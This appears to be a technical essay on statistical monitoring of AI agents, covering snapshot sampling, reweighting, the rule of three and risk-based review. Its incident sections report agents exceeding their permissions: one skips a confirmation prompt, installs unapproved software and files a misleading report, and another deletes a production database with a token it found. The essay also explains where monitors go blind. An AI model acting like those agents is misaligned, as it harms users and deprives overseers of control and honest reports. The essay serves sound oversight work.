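Choosing carefully which records to review can make up for the extra width of the confidence interval. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 33,403 species labels from wildlife records in Kenya. Its method predicts the corrections, sends experts more often to large groups of uncertain records, and reweights what they find. It needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence, compared with 4,021 for an existing confidence-sequence method. The records and errors were real, but a margin of two percentage points would be of little use if only 1% of agent sessions were harmful.

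### What the weights depend on

These corrections are right on average only if four conditions hold:

- Every item has an inclusion probability above zero, and the overseers know what it is.
- The overseers know the durations, if the weights depend on them.
- Selection doesn't depend on the agents' behaviour, except in ways that the probabilities already take into account.
- Reviewers label what they see correctly.

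If an item has no chance of being sampled, no observed item represents it. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) gives the example of a web survey, which cannot reach households without internet access. For agents, the equivalent is a team whose sessions never reach the monitoring system.

A sampling probability can also be above zero but wrong. Suppose a company reviews 10% of its stored actions and gives each reviewed action a weight of ten. If 14.5% of all actions never reached storage, its estimate of the total number of actions will be 14.5% too low.

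Errors in duration matter most for short events. Recording a two-second event as lasting one second doubles its weight from 30 to 60. The same one-second error raises the weight of a 30-second event only from 2 to about 2.07.

Reweighting allows selection to depend on behaviour in some ways, such as when reviewers open flagged sessions at a higher rate that they set themselves. The weights can't account for an agent that behaves differently when it expects a check.

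Reviewers' mistakes carry over into the estimate. If they overlook a fifth of the harmful sessions they open, the estimate of 360 falls to 288. Wrongly labelling 1% of harmless sessions as harmful would add about 96, because harmless sessions are far more common. Opening more sessions would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting these errors.

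## Why very brief actions defeat reweighting

If a program takes a snapshot every 60 seconds, a command that runs for 0.05 seconds has a one in 1,200 chance of appearing in one. Inverse-probability weighting therefore counts each such command recorded as 1,200 commands. If agents run 900 of these commands a day, the snapshots catch an average of 0.75 commands a day, and 0.75 × 1,200 = 900. The estimates therefore average out to the true number over many days, but the estimate for any one day is far off because it must be a multiple of 1,200.

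| Commands caught in a day | Chance | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 1,200 |
| 2 | 13% | 2,400 |
| 3 or more | 4% | 3,600 or more |

The closest the estimate can come to the true number, 900, is 1,200. Its standard deviation is about 1,039, which is larger than the true number itself. For 900 two-second events, the standard deviation is only about 162. The standard deviation as a share of the true number is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of sightings. That expected number is 0.75 here and 30 for the two-second events.

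Overseers can't detect this problem from the usual margin of error, because analysts calculate it from the observed events alone. On the 47% of days with no sightings, the overseers would report zero commands with a margin of error of zero.

Overseers would need about 133 days of snapshots to bring the standard deviation of the daily average down to 10% of the true number, compared with a little over three days for the two-second events. The agents would also have to keep running the same commands at the same rate throughout the 133 days, and the company will probably have changed the model by then.

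On a day with no sightings, an upper bound is more useful than an estimate. If agents had run 3,600 of these commands, the snapshots would have missed all of them only about 5% of the time, so overseers can say with 95% confidence that agents ran no more than about 3,600. This limit is roughly three times the interval between snapshots divided by the duration of a command, so it rises to about 36,000 for commands that last five milliseconds.

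### Rare sightings and impossible ones

Overseers who keep collecting snapshots will eventually see an action that has a one in 1,200 chance of appearing in one, but their estimate will always miss actions that have no chance of appearing, such as those of a team outside the monitoring system.

The design of the monitoring system can also leave some actions with no chance of being recorded. Reading a customer's address doesn't change the file, so hourly copies of the file can't show that anyone read it. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) describes a script for logging Claude Code's actions that missed every failed command when it was first released. Claude Code signals successes and failures separately, and the script responded only to successes.

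Timing can also reduce the chance of recording an action to zero. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed two weeks of traffic from a large platform for general-purpose agents. About 36% of tasks started automatically, without a message from a user, and many of these repeated every few minutes. Suppose such a task starts exactly on the minute and runs one brief command three seconds later. Snapshots taken on the minute will never include the command, although the formula gives it a one in 1,200 chance. Taking the snapshots at random moments would make the formula correct again.

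Statisticians call a quantity identified if different values of it would produce different patterns of data. Over 100 days, 900 brief commands a day would produce about 75 sightings and 90 a day would produce about 7.5. The rate of brief commands is therefore identified, and although estimates of it have high variance, enough data will distinguish the two rates. The unconnected team's activity isn't identified, because the records look the same whether it runs 500 commands a day or none, so collecting more of the same records doesn't help.

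A monitor that takes a snapshot every minute will catch an average of 0.75 commands a day whether an agent runs 900 commands of 0.05 seconds, 90 of half a second or 45 of one second. If the snapshots show elapsed time only in whole seconds, every sighting reads zero in all three cases. Overseers could then collect snapshots for years without knowing whether there were 45 commands a day or 900, unless they learned the duration from another source.

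### What stored records can settle

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) examines the same limit in a different setting, where someone has to approve an agent's proposed change using only stored records. For example, an agent might propose a new rule about who can reach which pages, and the rule might handle every stored request correctly. Those same requests are consistent with the rule staying safe after approval, but also with it harming a small group of users if different people start reaching a sensitive page.

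Suppose a reviewer approves with probability p, rejects with probability q and declines to decide with probability r. Because the records are identical, these probabilities are the same whether the change is safe or harmful. The chance of a wrong decision is p if the change is harmful and q if it is safe. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two is at least

(1 − r) / 2

A reviewer who always decides will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. If the reviewer declines to decide 20% of the time, that minimum falls to 40%. No method of analysing the same records can do better.

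Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated cases, one safe and one harmful, with identical records. Nine decision rules each gave the same answer for both members of every pair. This confirms that the simulation works as intended, but it doesn't show how often real records are so uninformative, and Behera and Payal acknowledge that the underlying argument is standard. The same argument applies to snapshots. An archive of file copies would look the same whether agents read no customer addresses in a month or 500, so nobody can use it to certify that they read none.

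New data can reveal the difference. In the simulation, a monitor that received new reports of harm, labelled by group, met the study's standard for correct decisions in all 272 pairs after 20,000 attempted observations. A harder test varied how far the harm rate was from the 15% limit, how rare the affected group was and how many reports were missing. The monitor became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four of the 18 combinations.

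If the group makes up 2% of users, 20,000 observations include about 400 from it. Even if the monitor checked the data only once, a rough calculation puts the kind of interval it uses at about 6.8 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a difference of 2.5 points. The new data had made the harm rate identifiable, but the variance of the estimate was still too high.

Without new data, overseers can still work out the lowest and highest possible share of harmful actions. Suppose the monitoring system covers 90% of actions, and 1% of the covered actions are harmful. The overall share is then 0.9% if all the uncovered actions are harmless and 10.9% if all of them are harmful. More data on the covered actions won't narrow this range, but an outside fact might. For instance, if the uncovered machines have no connection to the production database, their agents can't have deleted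 a table in it.

Outside data can also reduce variance. If overseers record every command for one randomly chosen hour, each of the 900 brief commands has a 1 in 24 chance of being recorded. The estimated daily total then has a standard deviation of about 144, and overseers would need 52 days of snapshots to match that precision. This assumes that the commands start independently and are spread evenly over the day.

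### How long agents' actions last

The 0.05-second command is a made-up example, but most agent actions are brief. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median call took 0.3 seconds, and one in a hundred took longer than 3.6 minutes. For Claude Code, 70% of calls took less than a second, but together they accounted for under 1% of the total time. The 4.9% of calls that took more than a minute accounted for 92% of it.

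Because of length bias, 5% of Claude Code's calls would account for more than 90% of sightings, and the 70% that finish within a second would account for less than 1%.

Even these durations may overstate how long a monitor could observe each action. Zhu and colleagues timed Claude Code's calls from request to result, which can include waiting for a person's approval. For most Codex calls, they also had the tool's own running time. The total time was longer than the running time by 1.1 seconds on average, but by only 0.13 seconds at the median.

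Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured processor and memory use once a second while agents worked on 144 software tasks, and found bursts that lasted one or two seconds. In one task, memory use peaked at 4,060 megabytes but averaged 264. A snapshot every minute would have between a 1 in 60 and a 1 in 30 chance of catching a burst that short. Sampling once a second could still miss anything shorter than a second, and reading or editing a file took less than half a second.

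Whole turns last much longer than single actions. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median turn at about 45 seconds. A snapshot every minute would catch a 45-second turn 75% of the time but still miss most of the actions in it. On the platform that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues studied, agents working in an automatic loop made requests to the model a median of 8.3 seconds apart, so about seven steps would fit between two snapshots.

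Agents also make tool calls in batches. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of records from agents that develop scientific ideas, the median message contained three tool calls and the largest contained 13. Coding agents seem to batch less, since the median step in Zhu and colleagues' data contained one call. If the 900 brief commands ran in batches of three, with the commands in each batch running simultaneously, the chance of seeing none in a day would rise from 47% to 78%, and each snapshot that caught a batch would add 3,600 to the estimate.

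Parallel work within one session may be rarer than the design of these systems suggests. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues looked at pairs of model requests that branched from the same earlier request and could in principle have run together. Only 0.225% overlapped in time. The figure covers model requests, not tool execution, but it suggests that much of the simultaneous activity on a busy system comes from separate sessions. Independent sessions don't cause the batching problem, because their commands start at unrelated times.

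### When the durations change

If snapshots don't show how long each action lasts, overseers have to calculate the weights from durations measured earlier. Suppose actions used to last d₁ seconds and now last d₂, and both are shorter than the sampling interval. The old weights will give an average estimate of

N × d₂ / d₁

where N is the true number. If a new model's commands finish twice as fast, the estimate halves, and overseers will think that the agents are doing less.

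The average length of a tool call can differ greatly between agents. In Zhu and colleagues' data, it was 16.8 seconds. *AgentServeSim* (2026) timed a simple coding agent on SWE-bench, a standard set of programming problems, and found an average of 1.09 seconds. Applying the first average to snapshots of the second agent would make the estimated number of calls about 15 times too low. The medians were much closer, at 0.3 and 0.2 seconds, but the number of sightings depends on the average, which a few long calls can raise substantially.

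How long an action takes also depends on the model. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that handing work to a sub-agent took 321.6 seconds with a Gemma model and 916 seconds with a Qwen model on the same benchmark. When Zheng, Yang and colleagues ran the same task three times with one model, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the agent found a different solution each time. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that the model's response time varied by up to 30 times within a single run. They also found that the slowest part of a system could change with the request, the model or how a company had set it up, so an old profile may no longer describe the system.

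Some durations are more stable. Anthropic found that the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Over a similar period, the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. With a snapshot every minute, a turn of that length would appear in about 45 snapshots instead of about 25. An overseer who still divided the number of sightings by 25 would estimate nearly twice as many long turns as there were.

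Speed can also change without a new model. Anthropic mentions a faster mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. In Zhu and colleagues' data, model output took up about 41% of the response time. If that share applied to a 45-second turn, the faster mode would shorten it to about 34 seconds, and a weight based on the old 45-second duration would undercount such turns by about a quarter.

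Overseers can remeasure durations after each change, but they have to match each call with its own result. *IdeaTrail* reports that agents reused identifiers for different calls in 723 sessions. A program that assumes each identifier is unique within a session could pair a call with a much later result and record a brief action as a long one.

### A monitor calibrated in seconds

A monitor that receives every action can still fail if its settings suit only a particular pace of action. Modgil tested one that keeps a running score modelled on human frustration. The score rises when an agent's actions go wrong and decays towards a resting level, with the gap halving every 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is 0.7 or higher.

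Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging sessions of 25 to 59 actions each and changed only the time between actions. The last column of the table counts sessions in which the score, after reaching 0.7, stayed there for at least 90% of the remaining actions.

| Seconds between actions | Sessions that reached 0.7 | Sessions in near-constant alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 19 | 17 |
| 15 | 14 | 2 |
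| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

The excess fades by less than 0.5% in one second and by 24% in a minute. The same mistakes therefore produced a constant alarm when the agent worked quickly, because they added to the score faster than it could fall, and no alarm when the agent worked slowly, because the score never got high enough. A comparison monitor that subtracted a fixed amount for each action, regardless of time, raised the same alarms at every pace.

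The evidence is narrow because all 20 sessions came from one agent's attempts at one set of programming problems. To find out how fast agents work, Modgil timed 65 gaps between actions by a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and got a median of 1.53 seconds, well inside the range of near-constant alarm. In the first version of the paper, Modgil claimed that autonomous coding in general falls in this range. He withdrew the claim in a correction because a companion paper had found that larger models in a production system worked more slowly and that their shorter sessions didn't produce a constant alarm. The 8.3-second median on the large agent platform falls between the table's rows for 5 and 15 seconds, where the outcome depends on the session.

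Sampling has an equivalent of the comparison monitor. If overseers review one action in 20, instead of checking once a minute what the agent is doing, every action has a 5% chance of selection however fast the agent works. But something has to register every action first.

### Shorter intervals and longer-lasting marks

Overseers can take snapshots more often, but the number they need grows in proportion to 1/T. To estimate the 900 brief commands with a standard deviation of 10% in a single day, they would need one every half second, or 172,800 a day, which is 120 times as many as before. To be certain of catching every command, they would need one every 0.05 seconds, or about 1.7 million a day. If each snapshot used 20 milliseconds of processor time, monitoring would take up 4% of one processor core at the first rate and 40% at the second.

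Rearranging the original 1,440 snapshots wouldn't help. Each can catch only commands that started in the previous 0.05 seconds, so together they cover at most 72 seconds of the day, or 1/1,200 of it.

The alternative is to make each action leave a trace that lasts longer than the interval between snapshots. Suppose agents create temporary files and delete them 0.05 seconds later. If the system moves deleted files to a holding folder for at least a minute, a snapshot every minute will catch all of them. With 900 files a day and a one-minute hold, the folder would contain fewer than one file on average, so it would take up little storage unless the files are very large.

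A running total can also leave evidence of brief actions. Linux counts the processes it has created since the computer started, so the difference between two readings includes even those that lasted a few milliseconds. The count doesn't show what the processes did or which agent started them.

The auditing system in *$A^2E$* (2026) leaves more detailed marks, storing each operation's start time, end time and outcome, along with a link to the operation that led to it. Overseers can then look up a 0.05-second tool call for as long as the company keeps the record, and they don't have to take its duration from an old measurement. *AgentSpy* (2026) similarly records each of an agent's actions at the system level while the agent runs in an isolated environment.

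Marks last only if agents can't delete them. An agent with permission to empty the holding folder could permanently remove a temporary file within a fraction of a second.

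## Why an accurate average does not protect against a rare, serious action

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions in a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, and reviewers open a random tenth of all actions the next day. They find about 100 harmful ones, multiply by ten and estimate 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 95. This is a good estimate of how often the agents cause harm, but the reviewers never open about 900 of the harmful actions. If one of the 1,000 deleted a customer's database, there is a 90% chance that they missed it. They also can't stop any of the harmful actions they do find, because those actions finished the day before.

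Estimating a rate, finding a particular harmful action and stopping it in time are separate aims. The estimated rate becomes more precise as reviewers find more harmful actions, but their chance of finding a particular one depends on the share of all actions they open. Suppose the company grows until its agents take 100 million actions a month, 10,000 of them harmful, and reviewers still open one million. They will again find about 100 harmful actions, so the standard deviation of their estimate stays at about 10% of the total number of harmful actions. But their chance of opening any particular harmful action falls from 10% to 1%.

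### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen actions and find no harm. If a share p of all actions is harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so overseers can say with 95% confidence only that the harmful share is no higher than that. At that rate, 10 million actions would include about 3,000 harmful ones.

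For a clean sample of n actions, the limit comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Drug companies use it when nobody in a trial had a certain side effect, since the drug may still cause that effect in people who take it later. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule to plan its tests. To claim that an agent causes damage in under 1% of runs, the testers need a few hundred runs without damage.

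If 3 in 10,000 actions are harmful, the next 10,000 actions have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action. To be 95% confident that none of 10 million actions is harmful, reviewers would have to check 9.5 million of them.

The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise harm when they see it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If reviewers of agents recognise only half of the harmful actions they open, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

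The sample has to be random too. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. That is much better evidence that there were none if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did. The residents who didn't answer may be the ones with something to report. Similarly, the agents outside the monitoring system may be the ones that took a serious action.

An upper limit on the chance of success in a single attempt can also be a poor guide to the risk over many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that tries each of the four stages of a dangerous task ten times and fails every time. At 97.5% confidence, this record is compatible with an 8.8% chance of success at every stage. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and at that rate its chance of finishing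 the task stays below 1% for up to 169 stage attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for only ten stage attempts.

Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests. The tests measure what an agent can do rather than what working agents have done, but the difference between 169 and ten also matters for monitoring. An agent that saves partial results to a file keeps its progress, so a few hundred recorded failures are less reassuring than they would be if it started over each time.

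### One large loss among millions of harmless actions

Suppose that one of the month's 10 million actions costs the company $1 million and the others cost nothing. Reviewers open a random 1%. Inverse-probability weighting divides any loss they find by 0.01, so the estimated loss is zero 99 times in 100 and $100 million otherwise. On average it is correct:

0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

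But no single month's estimate is close to $1 million, and the standard deviation is about $9.95 million. Estimates of very brief commands have the same problem with small probabilities. If 1,000 harmful actions had cost $1,000 each, the total would also have been $1 million, but the standard deviation would have been about $315,000.

Even if such an action happened every month for a year, there would be an 89% chance that all 12 estimates were zero. An overseer who saw 11 zeros and one estimate of $100 million might well take the large number for a mistake.

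An overseer who knows the exact average loss per action still can't tell one serious loss from many small ones. A loss of $1 million over 10 million actions averages ten cents per action, whether one action destroys a company's customer records or every action wastes ten cents of computing time. The company could treat the wasted computing time as a running cost, but it could not plan in the same way for the loss of its records.

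### How long harm waits for a check

A lasting effect that begins at a random moment waits on average half the sampling interval, or T/2, for the next snapshot. The wait is 30 minutes with hourly snapshots and about 15 days with a monthly review of access permissions. It gets longer if checks can overlook the effect. If each check notices it with probability s, independently of the others, the average wait is

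T × (1/s − 1/2)

If a daily check notices the effect of an action half the time, the average wait before it is noticed is 36 hours. The wait could be much longer if the check misses the effect for a fixed reason, such as never opening the right folder, because it will then miss it every day.

More frequent checks reduce harm that builds up over time. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that in March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. An hourly check of who could read that data would have found the exposure after 30 minutes on average, and a check every five minutes would have found it after two and a half. Neither would have recovered any copies people had already made.

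When an agent deletes files one after another, each deletion may be final, but the remaining ones can still be prevented. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code did this. If the deletion happened as alleged, and at a steady pace, the first of a series of once-a-minute checks would have come after 30 seconds on average, when about 14,000 files were already gone. The other 34,000 would have survived only if the check could stop the agent immediately.

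A review that happens after a single irreversible action cannot prevent the loss. Checking more often only lets overseers learn of it sooner, though that can still help if the agent might repeat the action. For example, if an agent deletes one customer's records every ten minutes, an hourly check will come too late for the first few customers but in time to protect the rest.

### A review the next morning

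Quick detection is also of limited use if the review covers the wrong places. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident in a university laboratory that used six AI agents for its daily work. One agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with unrestricted command-line access, recommended installing a new software tool. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and responsible for oversight, objected, and the laboratory's head decided against the tool. The oversight agent told the first agent to stand down, and the first agent acknowledged the message.

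Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the same tool and asked for any insights from the day. The agent recommended the tool again. He replied "continué", which he normally used to mean "keep talking". The agent treated this as approval and began installing it.

The first attempt stopped at a prompt that required a person's answer. The agent reran the command with an option that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 folders of add-ons and overwrote the registry that listed the laboratory's own 17. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried to install another with administrator rights, but the system blocked the second installation. Twelve minutes after the thread arrived, the head of the laboratory noticed and told the agent to stop, which it did.

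In a routine review about 18 hours after the incident, the oversight agent found and removed the unauthorised package. It missed the 107 folders and the damaged registry, which nobody found until a forensic review three days after the incident. The first agent's report hadn't helped, because it described a failed installation that lacked a required program and didn't mention that the agent had acted without permission.

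That review would have missed the changes whenever it was run, because it covered installed packages and not the file system or the registry. The folders sat on the disk for three days, so any listing of that directory in that time would have included them, and an hourly listing would have done so about 70 times. Cuadros and Maiga recommend comparing the whole file system and registry with their earlier state after any incident.

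The laboratory could repair everything, partly because the system had blocked the last step. If the forced installation had destroyed research data, even the person who intervened after 12 minutes would have been eight minutes too late. This is one incident in an unusually permissive system, and one of the two investigators built the system and took part in the events. However, the timeline comes mostly from system logs, so it is stronger evidence than the agent's later explanation of its motives.

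### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account. A coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, which hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the most recent backups.

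*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms that an agent found the token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The request was valid, so the system carried it out immediately and offered no way to undo it. Only Crane gives the figure of nine seconds.

Detection was fast. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That was far quicker than any scheduled review, but it was too late to stop the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were serving people whose bookings were no longer in the system.

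Railway eventually recovered everything, but PocketOS had to run its business for more than a day as if the deletion were permanent. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but the route the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

Like the holding folder for temporary files, the delay gives a periodic check a chance to find the deletion, and here it also leaves time to undo it. If the check covers pending deletions and somebody acts on what it finds, a daily check will always come in time, while a weekly check will come in time for only two deletions in seven.

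Other reports of agents destroying data are less well supported than the PocketOS deletion, which the company that carried it out has confirmed. For example, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Choosing what to review by its consequences

Overseers can review riskier actions at higher rates, examining every irreversible action, a large share of other risky ones and a random sample of the rest. Examining every item in a class is called certainty selection, because each item's inclusion probability is one. The table shows one way to divide 100,000 reviews among 10 million actions, the same number of reviews that a flat rate of 1% would require.

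| Type of action | Actions | Review rate | Reviews | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 20,000 | 100% | 20,000 | 1 |
| Reversible changes to important systems | 480,000 | 10% | 48,000 | 10 |
| Everything else | 9,500,000 | 0.34% | 32,000 | 297 |

If the $1 million action is in the top row, reviewers are certain to open it. It has a weight of one, so its estimated cost is exactly $1 million every time. The weights also keep the estimate for all 10 million actions unbiased.

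The drawback is a weaker check on the bottom row. If its 32,000 reviews find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 890 harmful actions among the row's 9.5 million. A flat 1% review rate would have meant 95,000 reviews of that row and, if they also found no harm, a limit of 300.

Review rates can also come from a formula. Suppose that an action of a certain type has a small probability q of causing harm, and that the harm would cost L. For a fixed number of reviews, the estimate of the total loss is most precise when the review rate is proportional to

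L × √q

An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $100 scores about 3.2. One with a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $1 million scores 10,000, or about 3,200 times as much. If reviewers open 0.1% of actions of the first type, the formula gives a rate of about 316% for the second. When the stakes are high enough to push the rate past 100%, as they are here, reviewers should open every action of that type, which is called certainty selection.

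That formula is meant for estimation. Overseers who mainly want to prevent losses should start with the actions that have the highest expected loss, q × L, and check them before they run. Examining every irreversible action the next morning would be certain to find the $1 million one, but too late to stop it.

Checking 20,000 irreversible actions a month in advance, at one minute each, would take a person about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs, and agents working at night would also have to wait for an answer. Companies will probably give most of this work to a monitoring model.

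Srikumar and Nguyen also want companies to set monitoring according to risk, and complain that engineering budgets now determine it. They cite Anthropic's filters for prohibited model outputs. The filters once added 23% to computing costs and now add about 1%, because a light check runs on all traffic and the more intensive analysis runs only on what that check flags.

The proposal sets the level of monitoring for each deployment, so an agent that summarises meeting notes gets less than one that checks loan applications. The PocketOS case shows a weakness in this approach. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment, which most companies would rate as low risk, and only its request to delete a volume was high-risk. A rule that applied to every deletion would have covered that request whatever the agent's task.

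### A test of selective auditing

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a system that selects actions for inspection by their content. A set of fixed rules, called the gate, decides which of an agent's pending actions need inspection. For each selected action, a monitoring model reads the agent's recent trace and returns a verdict before the action runs. The system flags a session after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. Before the test, the monitoring model had improved the rules and its own instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms.

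The main test replayed 149 stored sessions of agents doing office tasks, 81 of them unsafe. None of the tasks had appeared in the tuning data.

| Method | Unsafe sessions detected | Safe sessions flagged | Inspections per session | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

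The full audit detected 66 unsafe sessions. With tuning, the gated system detected 56 of these and three others, while inspecting 29% as often. Inspecting a random 29% of actions would have detected far fewer unsafe sessions, only about 23% of them if each contained a single revealing action.

The result before tuning shows that a simple rule for choosing which actions to inspect can miss many detections. The gate selected every action that could change something or send information out. It made only 19% fewer inspections than the full audit but lost more than half of the detections. The tuned version also gave the monitor better instructions, so the improvement from 37.0% to 72.8% isn't due to the gate alone.

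The monitor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safeguards sometimes refused to process a harmful trace. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm, which is a sensible precaution in practice, but 14 of the tuned system's 59 detections depended on it. Without the refusals, the tuned system's detection rate was at least 55.6%, compared with at least 64.2% for the full audit. The exact rates are unknown because inspection of a session stopped at the refusal.

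The false alarm rate is also uncertain. It was 5.9% in the main test but 24.2% in an earlier validation set. Even 5.9% would be high for a real system, where unsafe sessions are much rarer than in the test. If one session in 1,000 were unsafe, 100,000 sessions would produce about 73 correct flags and 5,900 false ones.

In two simulated multi-agent systems, with ten attacks on each, the gate and the full audit both caught all 20 attacks before the harmful action ran, and the gate used 82% to 86% fewer tokens than the audit. But benign sessions in these simulations almost never triggered the gate, so the reduction would probably be smaller in real use.

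### Harms that the rules don't cover

Rules and risk scores reflect what their makers expect to go wrong, so they may give an unfamiliar harm a low priority. The test provides some evidence of this. The full audit detected ten unsafe sessions that the tuned gate missed, and in five of them the gate had skipped the revealing action. The skipped actions were a software upgrade, a call from a Python program that matched no keyword, a final report and two mouse clicks. The records identified clicks by number, not by the button's text, so no rule could have told a click on "delete" from a click on "close". In the other five sessions, the monitor inspected the right actions but judged them too leniently.

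The usual remedy is to review a random sample of everything else, so that even an action that looks harmless has some chance of being checked. But a new kind of harm can occur many times before reviewers see a case of it. At the 0.34% rate in the example, it would have to occur 206 times for there to be an even chance that reviewers had opened at least one case, and 888 times for a 95% chance. If it occurred ten times, the chance would be about 3%.

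Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, measured how much random testing it takes to be reasonably sure that few new kinds of failure remain. They estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. A classic method, the Good-Turing estimator, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions, because many one-off discoveries suggest there are more to come. If 3,000 sessions contained 150 kinds of failure that appeared only once, the chance would be about 5%.

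Their own method produces an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often testers look at it, and it relies on the same kind of imaginary bets as the confidence sequences for agents' success rates. They tried the method on records of real coding sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 labelled sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Another version, which used an imperfect automatic labeller and checked only some of its labels, needed 896 checked labels but went through 8,943 sessions. As with other weighted estimates, every real failure must have some chance of being checked, including those the automatic labeller labels harmless.

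A 10% chance per session is still high. By the rule of three, lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sessions, even if no new kind of failure appeared in any of them. Li and colleagues designed the method for testing before release, when tasks come from a known source. It counts a new way of misnaming a file the same as a new way of deleting a database, so a low limit would show that new failures are rare, but not that the remaining ones are mild.

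Random review works best against harms that recur. Once reviewers find one case, they can search the stored traces for others and add a rule that catches later cases without relying on the random sample. Random review offers almost no protection against an unfamiliar harm that happens once. The 48-hour hold on deletions protects against some of these harms because it applies to every deletion, whatever the agent's reason.

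## When agent behaviour depends on the timing of checks

Suppose an agent runs a job for the first ten seconds of every hour, and a monitoring program takes a snapshot 30 seconds into every minute. The job finishes 20 seconds before the hour's first snapshot, so no snapshot includes it. By the usual formula, duration divided by sampling interval, each run would have a one-in-six chance of appearing in a snapshot, and overseers would expect to see the job four times a day.

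If the program took its snapshots five seconds past every minute, it would catch all 24 runs. Each would get a weight of six, and the overseers would estimate 144 runs a day. The formula gives the correct count only on average across all possible schedules, because snapshots taken at ten of the 60 seconds in a minute catch every run and those taken at the other 50 catch none. A company uses one schedule, so its estimate is either zero or 144, and more days of data won't change it.

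The remedy is to take each snapshot at a freshly chosen random moment within its minute. Each run then has a one-in-six chance of appearing, whatever time the job starts, and the chance of catching at least one of the day's 24 runs is

1 − (5/6)²⁴ ≈ 98.7%

The estimate now averages 24 runs a day, with a standard deviation of about 11 that shrinks with more days of data. Choosing one random second and using it for every check would also be right on average, but the standard deviation would stay at about 54.

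Coincidences like this are quite likely where agents' tasks start automatically every few minutes. People also tend to schedule jobs for round times such as midnight, and whoever sets up the monitoring may well pick the same times.

### Aliasing

A repeating job can also drift out of step with the snapshots. Suppose an agent runs a ten-second job every 61 seconds, and the program takes a snapshot every 60 seconds. Each snapshot falls one second earlier in the job's cycle than the one before, so the job appears in ten snapshots in a row and then in none of the next 51. The job runs 60 times in those 61 minutes, but the snapshots make it look like a single event lasting about ten minutes.

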